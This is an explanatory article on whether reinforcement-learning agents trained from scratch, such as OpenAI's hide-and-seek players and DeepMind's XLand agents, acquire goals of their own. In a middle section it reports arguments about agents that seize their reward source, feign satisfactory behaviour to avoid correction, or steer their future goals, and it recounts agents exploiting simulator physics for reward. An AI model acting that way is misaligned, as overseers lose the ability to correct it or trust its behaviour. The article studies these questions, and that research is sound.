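# Do Agents Trained from Scratch in Open-Ended Environments Acquire Goals of Their Own?

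## What it would mean for a trained agent to have a goal

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes in observations, acts on them, and receives a number that scores the result. Over many attempts, training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Today's best-known AI systems combine this method with large amounts of human writing, but a smaller line of research uses no human material. OpenAI trained simulated players this way to play hide-and-seek, and DeepMind trained agents on millions of generated tasks in a simulated world called XLand. Both sets of agents ended up doing things that look purposeful.

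It is hard to say whether the agents trained in XLand had goals of their own. *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), DeepMind's plain-language account of XLand, reports that the agents experiment and use tools, but says it is "difficult to pinpoint intentionality" in this behavior. This is partly because there is little evidence, and partly because "goal" has several meanings in this field and people switch between them without noticing.

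### Learning from reward

Picture an agent in a walled yard with a purple ball, a yellow cube and a mat. At each step it receives an image of whatever is in front of it and picks a movement: forward, turn, grab, let go. The designers want it to fetch the ball, so they write a rule that gives 1 for every step on which the ball lies on the mat and 0 for every other step. That number is the reward. One attempt from start to finish is an episode, after which the yard resets. (The yard is invented, but its ingredients are realistic.)

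The agent's policy is its learned mapping from what it has observed so far to the actions it takes. In practice the policy is a neural network, a function whose output depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the agent moves haphazardly at first. Occasionally the ball ends up on the mat and the agent receives a reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the actions that came before the reward become slightly more probable in similar circumstances. The reward doesn't show which of those actions mattered. In its teaching notes, the Gureckis Lab compares reward to a grade, which shows a student how well an exam went but not how to answer any particular question.

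Training doesn't push up the reward at any single moment. It pushes up the return, which is the reward added over the whole episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, the technical paper on XLand, use episodes of 900 steps, about two minutes of play. With that length the return is

R = γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ⁹⁰⁰r₉₀₀

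where r₁ is the reward at step 1 and so on, and γ, the discount factor, is a number a little below 1. Training aims at the average of R over all the ways an episode might go. Suppose γ is 0.99. An agent that gets the ball onto the mat at step 100 and leaves it there earns a return of about 36.6. If it takes until step 200, it earns about 13.4. Without discounting the two totals would be 801 and 701, which is hardly a difference at all. So discounting puts a premium on speed, and it also makes the distant future nearly worthless. Whatever happens after step 900 counts for exactly nothing.

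If we add a second agent to the yard, one that earns reward while the ball is *off* the mat, every improvement in one agent makes the other's problem harder, and nobody has to design the harder problem. Training an agent with or against copies or earlier versions of itself is called self-play. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that beat champion programs at chess and Go, learned this way from little more than the rules.

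Training "from scratch" means that the weights start out random and that no human demonstrations or text go into the training, so the agent has no human behaviour to copy. People still influence the agent, because they built the yard, wrote the reward rule and decided what the agent can see.

Agents trained from scratch are worth studying separately because they don't learn from human text. A language model first learns to predict such text, and reinforcement learning then adjusts it. If the model later schemes towards some end, there are at least two possible explanations. The reward training may have produced the scheming, or the model may have picked it up from people and fictional characters in its training text who schemed towards ends of their own. The second explanation isn't available for an agent trained from scratch, but the toy environment it was trained in is the only world it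 has experienced.

Interest in learning without human material revived in 2025. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argued that the useful supply of human data is running out, and that agents will have to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. David Silver led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding the modern field. Their proposal still allows agents to start with some human data. One of their main examples, the mathematics system AlphaProof, began with about a hundred thousand human-written proofs and then generated a hundred million more. Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence in London (Kahn, 2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*). The company's method is stricter, and two of its investors describe it as "no pre-training, no human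 data" (Huang and Lin, *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*). By April it had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion (Tech.eu, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence launches with record-breaking $1.1B Seed round*), and its backers included the British government's Sovereign AI fund (Sovereign AI, 2026). Wojciech Czarnecki, who co-wrote the XLand paper, was among its September recruits (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*). Sutton left the startup Keen Technologies in July to set up Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that keep learning for as long as they run (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*).

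### Three things that go by the name of "goal"

Reinforcement learning researchers often treat the reward function, the rule the designers wrote, as the agent's goal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, count this habit among the field's dogmas under the name of the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising some reward signal. Even if the hypothesis is true, it is a claim about what a reward can *express*. A designer could write exactly the right reward for fetching a ball, train a network on it for a year, and get one that pursues something else.

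"Goal" can also refer to the goal description that some agents receive as an input. Suppose a board on the yard's wall shows "purple ball on mat" in most episodes and "yellow cube on mat" in a few, and the reward rule always matches the board. The agent sees the board but not the reward. In XLand, Stooke and colleagues likewise give each player a description of its own goal but leave the reward out of its observations, so the player has to work out from what it sees whether it has succeeded. Other designs do show the agent its reward.

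A goal can also mean whatever the trained network pursues, if it pursues anything. Suppose we finish training, freeze the weights, and delete the code that calculates the reward. An agent that never observed its reward will behave exactly as before, because nothing that feeds into its actions has changed. If it still has a goal, that goal must come from its weights together with its current observations.

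This need not match the designers' rule. If the ball was the only purple object in every episode where the task was to fetch it, an agent that fetches balls and an agent that fetches purple things would have collected identical rewards throughout training, so the training record could not show which of the two the agent had become. The difference appears only when the yard contains a purple cube and a yellow ball. If the agent then skilfully carries the purple cube to the mat, that is goal misgeneralisation, which is the competent pursuit, in a new situation, of something other than what the designers meant the reward to teach.

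### Three descriptions of the same agent

Say the agent now delivers the ball nearly every time. At least three different descriptions fit.

The agent may have a **unified goal**, which is one outcome that it pursues across different tasks and situations and that explains its choices in all of them. The outcome could be the ball being on the mat, or something more abstract, like a high reward. Walking, climbing and moving obstacles are then instrumental behaviour, which the agent uses to reach the outcome and doesn't pursue for its own sake. An article from the Future of Life Institute illustrates this kind of explanation with game-playing programs. Some of AlphaGo's moves make little sense by the usual standards of good Go, such as taking territory, and are best explained by the fact that they lead to a win later. AlphaGo only plays Go, though, and a unified goal must also hold across tasks.

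The agent may instead be a **goal-conditioned policy**, which takes the current goal description as an input and acts on it. Such an agent has a general skill at achieving goals, and it applies that skill to a different goal when the description changes.

Or the agent may have only a **behavioural repertoire**, a set of learned behaviours, each triggered by certain situations, without a single outcome that they all serve. For example, it may walk towards a purple patch when there is one ahead, grab a ball when one is within reach, and walk to the mat and let go when it is holding something and the mat is in view. In a familiar yard, these behaviours in sequence bring the ball to the mat every time, and anyone watching would call it fetching.

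The boundaries are blurry. A goal-conditioned policy could easily consist internally of many habits that each depend partly on the board. It is probably best to treat the three as competing summaries and ask which predicts the agent's behaviour in situations it hasn't encountered.

The answer matters because the older arguments that advanced AI would be dangerous mostly assumed it would have a unified goal. On these arguments, training a powerful system on reward produces a maximiser of something, with reasons to protect itself and its goal. The safety researcher Michael Cohen discusses one such argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. In that argument, an advanced agent can't be sure during training what the source of its reward really is, and may end up seizing control of that source.

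Responses to Silver and Sutton show the same disagreement. They propose a reward that adapts to the user. The system would combine measurable signals, such as heart rate or exam results, according to what the user wants, and revise the combination when people show concern. A badly chosen reward could then be corrected gradually before it did great harm, though they admit that perfect alignment isn't guaranteed. The essay *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* instead predicts an AI with "callous indifference" to human life that cooperates only while cooperation benefits it. Gradual correction is much easier if the agent doesn't care which reward comes next. An agent with a settled goal of its own would have a reason to appear satisfactory and prevent the correction. Much of this dispute therefore depends on which description would be true of agents that nobody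 has built yet, and existing agents are the closest thing to evidence.

### Where the descriptions come apart

Four kinds of change can distinguish between the descriptions, some more clearly than others. In the table, the ball had been behind a low wall on the left during training, and it was the target shown on the board in nearly every episode. An agent that pursued only the ball would have lost very little reward, because the cube was the target in only a few episodes.

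| What changes | Unified goal (ball on the mat) | Goal-conditioned policy | Behavioural repertoire |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task: the ball sits on a ledge, with a plank nearby | Finds a way up, perhaps one it never used in training | Finds a way up, provided the board asks for the ball | Copes where the scene looks familiar; otherwise bumps into the ledge |
| The goal input: the board shows "purple ball off mat" | Brings the ball to the mat anyway | Keeps the ball away from the mat | Probably brings the ball, since "purple ball" triggers that routine |
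| A habit stops paying: the ball lies in plain view on the right | Goes right once it sees the ball | Goes right once it sees the ball, if the board asks for it | Makes the trip to the left-hand wall regardless |
| Influence over future goals: a lever controls what the board will show | Sets the board to "purple ball" and keeps it there | Leaves the lever alone unless it helps with the current instruction | Pulls it only by accident, or because it resembles something familiar |

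Giving an agent a new task is the easiest test to run, but its results are also the easiest to over-interpret. An agent with a large enough repertoire can succeed at many new tasks using habits it has already learned, and one trained in a million yards has met plenty of ledges. How an agent fails is therefore more informative than whether it succeeds. If it is pursuing an outcome, it should fail when it lacks a necessary skill or piece of information. An agent that relies on habit can fail even when the ball is a step away and nothing blocks its path, because the cue that usually triggers the behavior is missing.

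Changing the goal input can help tell a unified goal from a goal-conditioned policy, but the choice of new input matters a great deal. An agent that obeys "yellow cube on mat" could have a separate routine for each instruction it met in training, so the table uses an instruction that recombines familiar words. If the agent brings the ball anyway, it might be pursuing the ball as a goal, running a routine, or acting without ever having learned what "off" means. Blocking its usual route would help separate some of these explanations. If it finds another way to deliver a ball that nobody asked for, a routine starts to look like a poor explanation.

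When a habit stops being useful, an agent's first few steps are weak evidence about whether it has a goal. If the ball has always been on the left, going left is a sensible guess with or without a goal, so what the agent does after the ball comes into view on the right is more informative. The same reasoning applies to instrumental behaviour. If an agent has learned to drag a plank to a ledge to reach a ball, and still drags the plank when the ball is on the ground, it is acting out of habit rather than to get the ball. This doesn't show that the agent has no goals. Training does little to remove a useless habit that wastes only a few steps, so an agent could pursue an outcome quite reliably while keeping a fair number of such habits.

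The lever is the test closest to the old worries. An agent whose only goal is the ball has a reason to use the lever to keep the board at "purple ball", because it would later neglect the ball if the instruction changed to the cube. An agent whose only goal is high reward should prefer whichever instruction is quickest to satisfy. A goal-conditioned policy acts on the current instruction and has no reason to influence the next one.

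It's also the hardest test to set up fairly. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away counts for less than a hundredth of the same reward now, and training has never rewarded the agent for anything that happens after the episode ends. So an agent that ignores a lever whose effect arrives in the next episode could still have a unified goal, just one that ends with the episode. The effect has to arrive within the same episode, and fairly soon. The agent also needs some way to learn what the lever does without earning extra reward for pulling it. Otherwise training may just add lever-pulling to its habits.

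## Observing strategies appear during training: hide-and-seek

In the best-known study of agents trained from scratch, *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put two teams of simulated players in an arena with boxes and ramps. One team earned reward for staying out of sight and the other for keeping the first team in sight. Over several hundred million games, the players learned to build forts, to break into them with ramps, and eventually to ride boxes across the floor, although they got no direct reward for touching objects. The researchers, nearly all at OpenAI, got most of their evidence by watching games from different stages of training and plotting how the players' handling of objects changed.

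### The rules and the training

Each team has one to three players. The arena contains two ramps, three to nine movable boxes (at least three of them long enough to work as wall panels), and fixed walls and rooms in random places. A player is a sphere that can move, turn, grab the nearest object and lock objects in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

A game lasts 240 steps. For the first 96 (40%), the seekers can't move and no one gets any reward, so the hiders have time to run away or move objects. After that, every hider gets +1 on each step when the whole team is out of sight and −1 on each step when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. The only other reward is a penalty of −10 for a player that strays too far outside the arena.

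The players don't see pictures. They receive the positions, speeds and sizes of nearby things, but only of things in front of them with nothing in the way. They also have a ring of distance sensors, a countdown for the preparation phase, and a marker showing which team each player is on. The reward isn't among these inputs. In the main experiments a single network controls every player on both sides, and only its inputs tell it whether it is currently hiding or seeking. (Giving each player its own network also worked, but took more games.)

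The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, a standard method that makes an action more probable if things go better than expected after it, and limits how far the policy can shift in one update. "Expected" here refers to the output of a second network, the value function V, which predicts the return from the current state. V sees the complete state of the arena, including whatever is hidden from the player, and it is only needed during training. The algorithm scores an action at step t by its advantage:

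A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …, where δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Each δ is the amount by which one step turned out better or worse than V predicted. Baker and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.998 and λ, which controls how quickly credit fades, to 0.95. The high γ makes preparation worthwhile because, at the start of the game, a reward at the end of the preparation phase counts for over 80% of its undiscounted value, compared with about 38% at a γ of 0.99.

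But credit fades much faster than value does. Suppose a hider locks a box into a doorway at step 30. The first reward arrives 67 steps later, and a surprise that far away gets a weight of (0.998 × 0.95)⁶⁷, which is less than 3%. So nearly all the reinforcement for locking the box has to come from V, which rises once the doorway is blocked, long before any seeker fails to find anyone. This matters for deciding what the hider has learned to pursue.

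### Six phases

At first the players move around aimlessly. Then the seekers learn to chase and the hiders learn to run, and these remain the main strategies for roughly 25 million games. Running is a weak defence, because the whole hiding team loses its reward when a seeker sees any one hider. The hiders then learn to use the preparation phase to push boxes together or against walls and lock them in place, making a shelter with no way in.

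Chasing didn't work once the hiders had sealed themselves in a fort. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to drag a ramp up to the fort, climb it and jump in. This put pressure on the hiders to deal with the ramps before the seekers could move. Within about 10 million more games, they learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building their fort.

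Baker and colleagues thought no new strategy would follow. But after a total of 380 million games, the seekers had learned to bring a box to one of the locked ramps, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the fort. This "box surfing" works because the simulator lets players push themselves along even when they aren't touching the floor, so a player that grips the box beneath it moves the box too. In the last phase, which Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* puts at 458 million games, the hiders also lock all the boxes before they build. This was only partly successful. The hiders' average reward kept falling, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything.

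The reward curve alone doesn't show these phases very well. One team's gain is the other's loss, so a flat line could mean that both teams are improving or that neither is. The researchers therefore tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many ended up locked. *AutoDIME* (2022), a later study that used a simpler version of the game, explains how to interpret such measurements. If ramps move more overall, the seekers are probably using them. If the increase occurs during the preparation phase, the hiders must be taking them away.

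This kind of escalation is called an autocurriculum. In *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) explain it with a one-player version of Go, where the player tries to surround as much of the board as possible with black stones. Once the player has learned the best solution, which is to line the edge, there is nothing left to learn. With an opponent playing white stones, the game has enough to learn to occupy people for millennia. Because the opponent keeps changing, a player that only tries to win still encounters new situations, which Leibo and colleagues call "exploration by exploitation".

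Agents that keep adapting to each other don't always make progress. In rock-paper-scissors, they can cycle through the same strategies forever, and a network that forgets its old strategies can do the same in a richer game. The hide-and-seek agents avoided this for as long as anyone ran the game. In the sixth phase the hiders still build forts and lock the ramps, so the newer defences add to the older ones. But Baker and colleagues doubt that the game has a seventh phase. That fits the general limit described in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025), where an autocurriculum can go only as far as the environment's strategies and the agents' capacity to learn allow.

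### What the progression depended on

Whether the players reached the fourth phase depended on the batch size. With the default settings, which used a batch of 64,000 short snippets of play for each update, reaching it took 132 million games and 34 hours. Halving the batch made little difference to the number of games required, but with 16,000 or 8,000 snippets the players never reached the fourth phase. Presumably useful accidents, such as a seeker falling off a ramp into an occupied fort, are so rare at first that noise obscures their effect in a small batch.

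The value function also needed information hidden from the player. When Baker and colleagues restricted it to what the player could see, training on the same computing budget never got past ramp use. This makes sense given how training assigns credit. A hider in a closed room can't see whether the seekers have a ramp outside, so value estimates based only on the hider's view can't distinguish a safe fort from one the seekers are about to enter.

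Then there is the variety of the arenas. The researchers removed it a piece at a time while keeping the batch size fixed:

| Players per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Phases reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
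| 1 | 3–9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 (boxes as moving shields) |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | None | 2 (boxes as moving shields) |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

Baker and colleagues conclude that randomness helps strategies emerge. I think the table supports a narrower claim than "more variety, more phases". With random walls in place, cutting the teams to one player each and fixing the boxes did not reduce the number of phases. The number fell when the walls were removed, but walls are building material as well as a source of variety. A hider with an existing wall behind it needs fewer boxes to close a fort. In the open, a lone hider seems to have found it easier to run away while holding a box between itself and the seeker.

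Other researchers have since reproduced part of the sequence. In *SRL*, Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the experiment on their own training system with the original settings and reached the first four phases up to five times faster. They also reached them in an arena twice the size. In *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) used a simpler version of the game that has only four phases. They reached all four with half the usual experience by restarting games from the positions where the players had most to learn. Yi Wu, one of the original researchers, worked on both papers, so they aren't fully independent. Neither paper reports box surfing, so the evidence for it still comes from OpenAI's own runs.

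*Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (Kamal, Niazi and Afzal, 2023) was a more independent attempt, and it was less successful. The players could fly, and the hiders learned to barricade themselves only with the help of a hand-designed series of levels. Without the levels, they ran away. The hiders also earned reward for closing doors and windows, so their forts aren't examples of unrewarded tool use. The first shelters appeared after 2.3 million steps, which Kamal and colleagues present as an improvement on OpenAI's 25 million. However, OpenAI's figure counts whole games of 240 steps each. The 2.3 million steps would be fewer than 10,000 such games, and OpenAI's hiders were still running away at that point.

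Most recent work uses different set-ups. *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025) pits a network that generates challenges against the agents that have to solve them. Training against a fixed, random opponent produced much shallower strategies, which supports the idea that complex strategies depend largely on the opponent adapting. *AgentGarten* (2026) returns to hide-and-seek, with one hider and one seeker that already have a general-purpose AI model's knowledge of objects and tools. They play in rounds of five games and write notes for their successors. The hiders were building shelters by the fourth round, and the seekers were crossing walls with a ramp by the tenth. These strategies took 25 million and 100 million games to appear in the original experiment, but *AgentGarten* isn't a replication because its players weren't trained from scratch.

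### Curiosity instead of opponents

Baker and colleagues tested whether agents would also learn to use boxes and ramps if they had a reason to explore but no opponent to beat. They trained these agents on intrinsic motivation, which is reward for finding something new. Their main version counts how often the agent has been in each state and gives a reward of 0.1/√N for a state it has visited N times, so the reward falls from 0.1 on the first visit to 0.01 on the hundredth.

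The results depended heavily on what counted as a state. When only the boxes' positions on the floor counted, the agent moved around and shifted the boxes a lot. It moved them less when rotation and speed also counted, and far less when everything the hide-and-seek players could observe counted. That's not surprising, because an agent can then produce a new state by turning slightly on the spot. A second method, random network distillation, rewards the agent when one network fails to predict another network's output, which tends to happen in unfamiliar states. It did only slightly better than counting states using the full set of observations.

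So competition was better than curiosity at getting agents to handle objects without anyone telling them which objects mattered. OpenAI adds in its blog post on the project that the curious agents moved things around in a "seemingly undirected fashion", while the hide-and-seek agents did recognisable things, like building shelters.

But behaving in a recognisable way is different from having a goal. An agent that pursued new arrangements of boxes, and was good at it, would look aimless to us because it would lose interest in each arrangement as soon as it had produced it. We recognise fort building easily because we know what forts are for. So this comparison is good evidence about which kind of training produces useful-looking skills, but rather poor evidence about which agents are pursuing goals.

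### Exploiting the simulator

The agents also exploited the physics in ways other than box surfing. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, describes an early version of the arena that had no outer boundary. The hiders learned to grab a wall panel and run away with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win this way, though OpenAI wrote in a caption, reproduced by Packt Hub, that they learned it only "in rare cases". OpenAI's researchers put up walls and added the penalty for leaving. Hiders then found that pushing a ramp into a corner at just the right angle sent it through the wall and out of the game. Tech Monitor reported that seekers could launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp.

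These exploits don't fit the definition of goal misgeneralisation, because the hiders were supposed to stay out of sight and they did. The designers' mistake was in the physics. The exploits show that training reinforces whatever leads to reward, including moves that no human player would consider part of the game. Hiders earn about the same reward whether they lock a ramp at the edge or push it out of the world.

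### Changing the reward and training again

In three further experiments, Baker and colleagues changed the reward and trained new agents.

The first added five food pellets near the middle of the arena. Each could give the hiders +1 per step, but only after the preparation phase, with a hider close by and the whole team out of sight. The hiders learned to build their forts around the food. The amount they ate fell as the seekers got better at chasing, rose once the hiders had forts, levelled off when the seekers discovered ramps, and rose again when the hiders learned to deal with the ramps.

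In the second, one food pellet was available at a time, and when a hider ate it, another appeared somewhere else in a central square. To eat safely, the hiders needed a fort around the whole square. When the square's sides were a sixth as long as the arena's, the hiders learned to build one after about 15 billion samples of experience. When the sides were a fifth as long, learning took about 45 billion samples. When they were a quarter as long, so that the square covered about 6% of the floor, the hiders settled on building a small fort for themselves and ignored the food.

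The food was still worth just as much, so if the agents' goal were whatever the reward function describes, we would expect them to keep trying to get it. Perhaps they can't enclose the bigger square with eight boxes in the time available, in which case giving up was sensible. But it could also be that a small fort was easy to discover and already gave a high reward, and that the agents never built enough successful large forts for training to reinforce them. Training can only strengthen behaviour that occurs, so agents are unlikely to learn to pursue a reward they hardly ever collect.

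The third experiment dropped hiding. Fifty food pellets were scattered over the middle of an empty room. The seekers earned +3 for each one they collected, and the hiders lost the same amount. After about 70 billion samples, the hiders had learned to push the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move, and wall them in with long boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to build a big fort around as much food as they could.

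The seekers ended up in the corner in every version of the game, but the details changed with the incentives. The version described above penalized hiders for going too close to the walls after the preparation phase. Without the penalty, the trap appeared in half the time, and one hider stayed inside it with the seekers. When the penalty applied for the whole game, the trap took twice as long to appear, and the hiders learned to stay near the middle and push the seekers away with a long box.

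### From strategies to goals

Baker and colleagues describe their players as agents that "intentionally change their environment to suit their needs". There is a good case for something like this. The hiders got no reward for moving boxes, yet they moved boxes in ways that kept them out of sight. They began locking ramps only after the seekers had begun using them. When food was part of the game, they built their forts around it. If the players valued handling objects for its own sake, it would be odd for this behaviour to depend so closely on the reward and on what their opponents did, so it looks instrumental.

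However, nearly all of this evidence compares different networks. The hider that ignores ramps and the hider that locks them have different weights, separated by tens of millions of games of training. The agents that built forts around food were trained with food. When the reward changes and new agents learn behaviour that suits it, this shows that training favours behaviour that earns reward, but not that any one trained agent steers towards an outcome.

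In the fourth phase, hiders lock the ramps while the seekers are still frozen, so they can't be reacting to anything the seekers have done in that game. A hider may have learned that seekers climb ramps and be acting to prevent that. Or it may have learned to drag a ramp to the edge and lock it whenever there's one around and the countdown is running. Both kinds of hider would earn the same reward against seekers that always use ramps. The way this experiment assigns credit makes the second kind quite easy to produce, since locking is reinforced at the moment it happens. The first kind is still possible, because representing what the locking is for might be an efficient solution for a network.

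The network cannot be pursuing a single concrete outcome in everything it does, because the same weights play both sides, keeping hiders out of sight in one role and exposing them in the other. Any unified goal would have to be abstract, such as "my team scores". A more natural description is a goal-conditioned policy, in which the team marker specifies the goal. But the marker only ever had two values, and the network saw both in every game, so two separate repertoires, one for each role, would have worked just as well.

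The trained players coped with somewhat larger games than they had practised on. The hiders' reward fell only gradually when there were four to six hiders, or three or four ramps. This suggests that the players' habits weren't so rigid that they depended on an exact layout. It is evidence of little more, because the network is designed to take in any number of objects, and locking a third ramp only repeats the same routine.

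Watching one game very carefully can't settle the matter either. Say two hiders lock the ramps and seal themselves in a room while a seeker circles outside. We'd naturally say they want to stay out of sight, but they might equally be pursuing an enclosed space, distance from seekers, or a state in which everything movable is locked, since all of these happen together in that game. We couldn't even tell whether a hider is concerned with its own visibility or the team's. Igor Mordatch, one of the researchers, told Quanta Magazine that the behaviour seemed humanlike but that it wasn't clear the agents' knowledge was organised in a humanlike way. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist who wasn't involved, asked in the same article whether work like this aims to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to produce agents that can solve problems they have never met. Hundreds of millions of games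 in one kind of arena could easily produce agents that fit only that niche but seem able to solve unfamiliar problems.

It would help to stop training and change one thing at a time. *ShuttleArena* (2026), a study of self-play in simulated badminton, does this with frozen copies of its players to test whether moving back into position after a shot is a real tactic or a cosmetic habit. A similar test for hide-and-seek could put a ramp inside the hiders' room, where no seeker can reach it once the door is blocked, and make the preparation phase just long enough to deal with either the ramp or the door. If the hiders blocked the door, they could be pursuing safety, or they could have a stronger habit for doors. If they locked the ramp and left the door open, it would be much harder to say that they were trying to hide.

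## Testing agents on games they have never played: XLand

Unlike the hide-and-seek players, the XLand agents trained on hundreds of thousands of games, and DeepMind tested them on games that weren't in the training set. An agent that does well on these new games can't just be replaying one routine per game, though it could still be combining routines it learned for familiar parts of games.

### From a goal to a reward

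An XLand task consists of a world, a goal for each player, and the policies that control the other players (the co-players). The world is a walled 3D landscape of tiles at different heights, with ramps between the levels. It contains movable cubes, spheres, pyramids and flat slabs in black, purple or yellow. There are up to three players, each with a gadget. A freeze gadget fixes an object in place for five seconds. A tagging gadget removes an object or a player for three seconds, after which it reappears where it started.

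The designers build goals from four relations: near, on, see and hold. Applying a relation to particular things gives a statement that is true or false at any moment, such as "the purple sphere is near the black cube". Stooke and colleagues define each relation precisely. "Near", for instance, means at most a metre apart, and players are 1.65 metres tall. There are 212 such statements, and a goal can also use the negation of any of them. A goal consists of one or more options joined by "or", and each option is one or more statements joined by "and". In the test games, a goal has at most three options, with at most three statements in each.

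One of their examples reads: hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere, or be near a yellow sphere while seeing an opponent who isn't holding it. Write φ₁ for "I hold a purple sphere", φ₂ for "I am near a yellow sphere", φ₃ for "I see an opponent" and φ₄ for "the opponent isn't holding the yellow sphere". Each φ is 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it's false. The reward at each step is then

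r = max[ min(φ₁, φ₂), min(φ₂, φ₃, φ₄) ]

The minimum acts as "and", because a single false statement makes it 0, and the maximum acts as "or". Suppose the player stands empty-handed beside the yellow sphere and is looking at an opponent who isn't holding anything. The purple-sphere option gives min(0, 1) = 0, the other gives min(1, 1, 1) = 1, and the player receives a reward of 1 on every step until something changes. If the opponent then grabs the yellow sphere, φ₄ falls to 0 and the reward stops, although the player hasn't moved. To get the reward back, the player can take the yellow sphere from the opponent, or fetch a purple sphere and stay near the yellow one.

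The player sees its own goal, as a grid of codes, but not its co-players' goals. It also gets a small colour image of what is in front of it and a few readings, such as whether it is holding something. The reward isn't among these inputs, so the player can't just try things until it sees the reward go up and then stop.

Alongside the reward training, the network learned to predict whether the statements in its current goal were true. The agent's ability to recognise success is therefore less surprising than it would be if it had come from reward training alone.

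### How the training chooses its tasks

Most randomly generated tasks are useless for training because they are either too hard for a beginner to ever complete or so easy that random actions complete them. XLand's training system therefore tests each candidate task by running the agent and a random policy on it ten times each. It keeps the task only if the random policy does badly, the agent usually does better, and the agent rarely gets a very high score. One possible setting would keep a task only if the random policy averages fewer than 5 steps of reward, the agent beats the random policy by at least 2 steps in all ten attempts, and the agent never gets more than 450 steps of reward out of 900.

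Thresholds that work early in training may not suit later stages, so a second process, called population-based training, adjusts them. A population of agents trains in parallel, each with its own thresholds. Periodically, the system compares the agents on a broad set of tasks. If one agent's scores are at least as good as another's from its weakest games up to its typical ones, and clearly better overall, the system replaces the weaker agent's weights and thresholds with the stronger agent's, then makes small random changes to some of the thresholds. This favours agents that are fairly good at all the games over agents that excel at only half of them and do very badly at the others.

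Stooke and colleagues repeated the whole procedure five times. Each new generation started from random weights, but for its first 4 billion steps the training also pushed its choices of action towards those of its teacher, the best agent from the previous generation. This process, called distillation, introduced no human behaviour, because the teacher had also learned from scratch. Distillation applied only on steps that followed an unrewarded step, so the students copied their teacher while the goal was unmet and learned for themselves what to do once it was met.

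The first two generations trained on an altered reward, which Stooke and colleagues call self reward-play:

r′ₜ = |rₜ − rₜ₋₁|

If the goal is to hold a purple sphere, picking it up changes r from 0 to 1 and earns the agent a reward of 1. Continuing to hold it earns no reward. Dropping it changes r back to 0 and earns another reward of 1. Training also sets the discount factor to 0 at each change, so later rewards don't count and the agent gains only by reaching the next change sooner.

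Self reward-play was meant to get young agents to interact with objects by rewarding them for changing things. Under the ordinary reward, an agent that can't yet tell whether it is succeeding may lose reward by moving an object, so it can easily learn to leave everything alone. Self reward-play also changed what the goal description meant. For the first two generations, "purple sphere in hand" was a condition to switch on and off, and from the third generation it was a condition to keep true.

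### What the scores measure

The test set combines 1,678 pairs of a world and a game with seven co-players each, for 11,746 tasks. The training system rejected any world or game that matched one in the test set, including games that matched after a swap of colours. The agents therefore couldn't have memorised the test games, but they could have trained on similar ones, because all games draw their statements from the same 212 and a training game could share most of its statements with a test game.

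| Score on the test set | Generation 2 | Generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward (participation) | 91% | 95% |
| Normalised score, 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| Normalised score, median | 79% | 112% |

Participation is easy to achieve, since an agent needs a reward on only one step in 900. Nearly all the tasks where the final agent earned no reward required it to make an unwilling co-player hold an object or stand on a particular floor. In another task, a bug had put the object out of reach. No human could have done these tasks either, so the agent earned some reward on every test task that a human could do.

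The normalised scores are more demanding. Some goals are easy to satisfy for nearly the whole episode and others only for a few seconds, so averaging raw rewards would mean little. The researchers instead divided the agent's reward on each game by a reference value, which is roughly what the best mixture of their trained agents could guarantee itself. A 10th percentile of 82% means that in nine games out of ten the agent got at least 82% of that reference. The median can exceed 100% because the reference comes from other trained agents and not from perfect play. (DeepMind's own summary has slightly lower figures, 94% for participation and 110% for the median.)

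Between the two generations, the agents improved mostly in their weakest games. After two generations of self reward-play, they could get a little reward in almost any game, but they had no incentive to keep getting it until they were trained on the ordinary reward, which taught them to do so.

Experiments that removed parts of the training method suggest that the choice of tasks mattered most. In the early phase, the full method reached 84% participation after 16 billion steps. Removing the task filter, then the zeroed discount and finally self reward-play made the result worse each time, and without any of the three the agents learned nothing useful. In a later phase, Stooke and colleagues measured the best agent's 10th percentile score. Dropping population-based training lowered it by about 20%, and also replacing the goal-attention module with a simpler design lowered it by roughly another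 30%. Removing only the task filter lowered it by about 65%.

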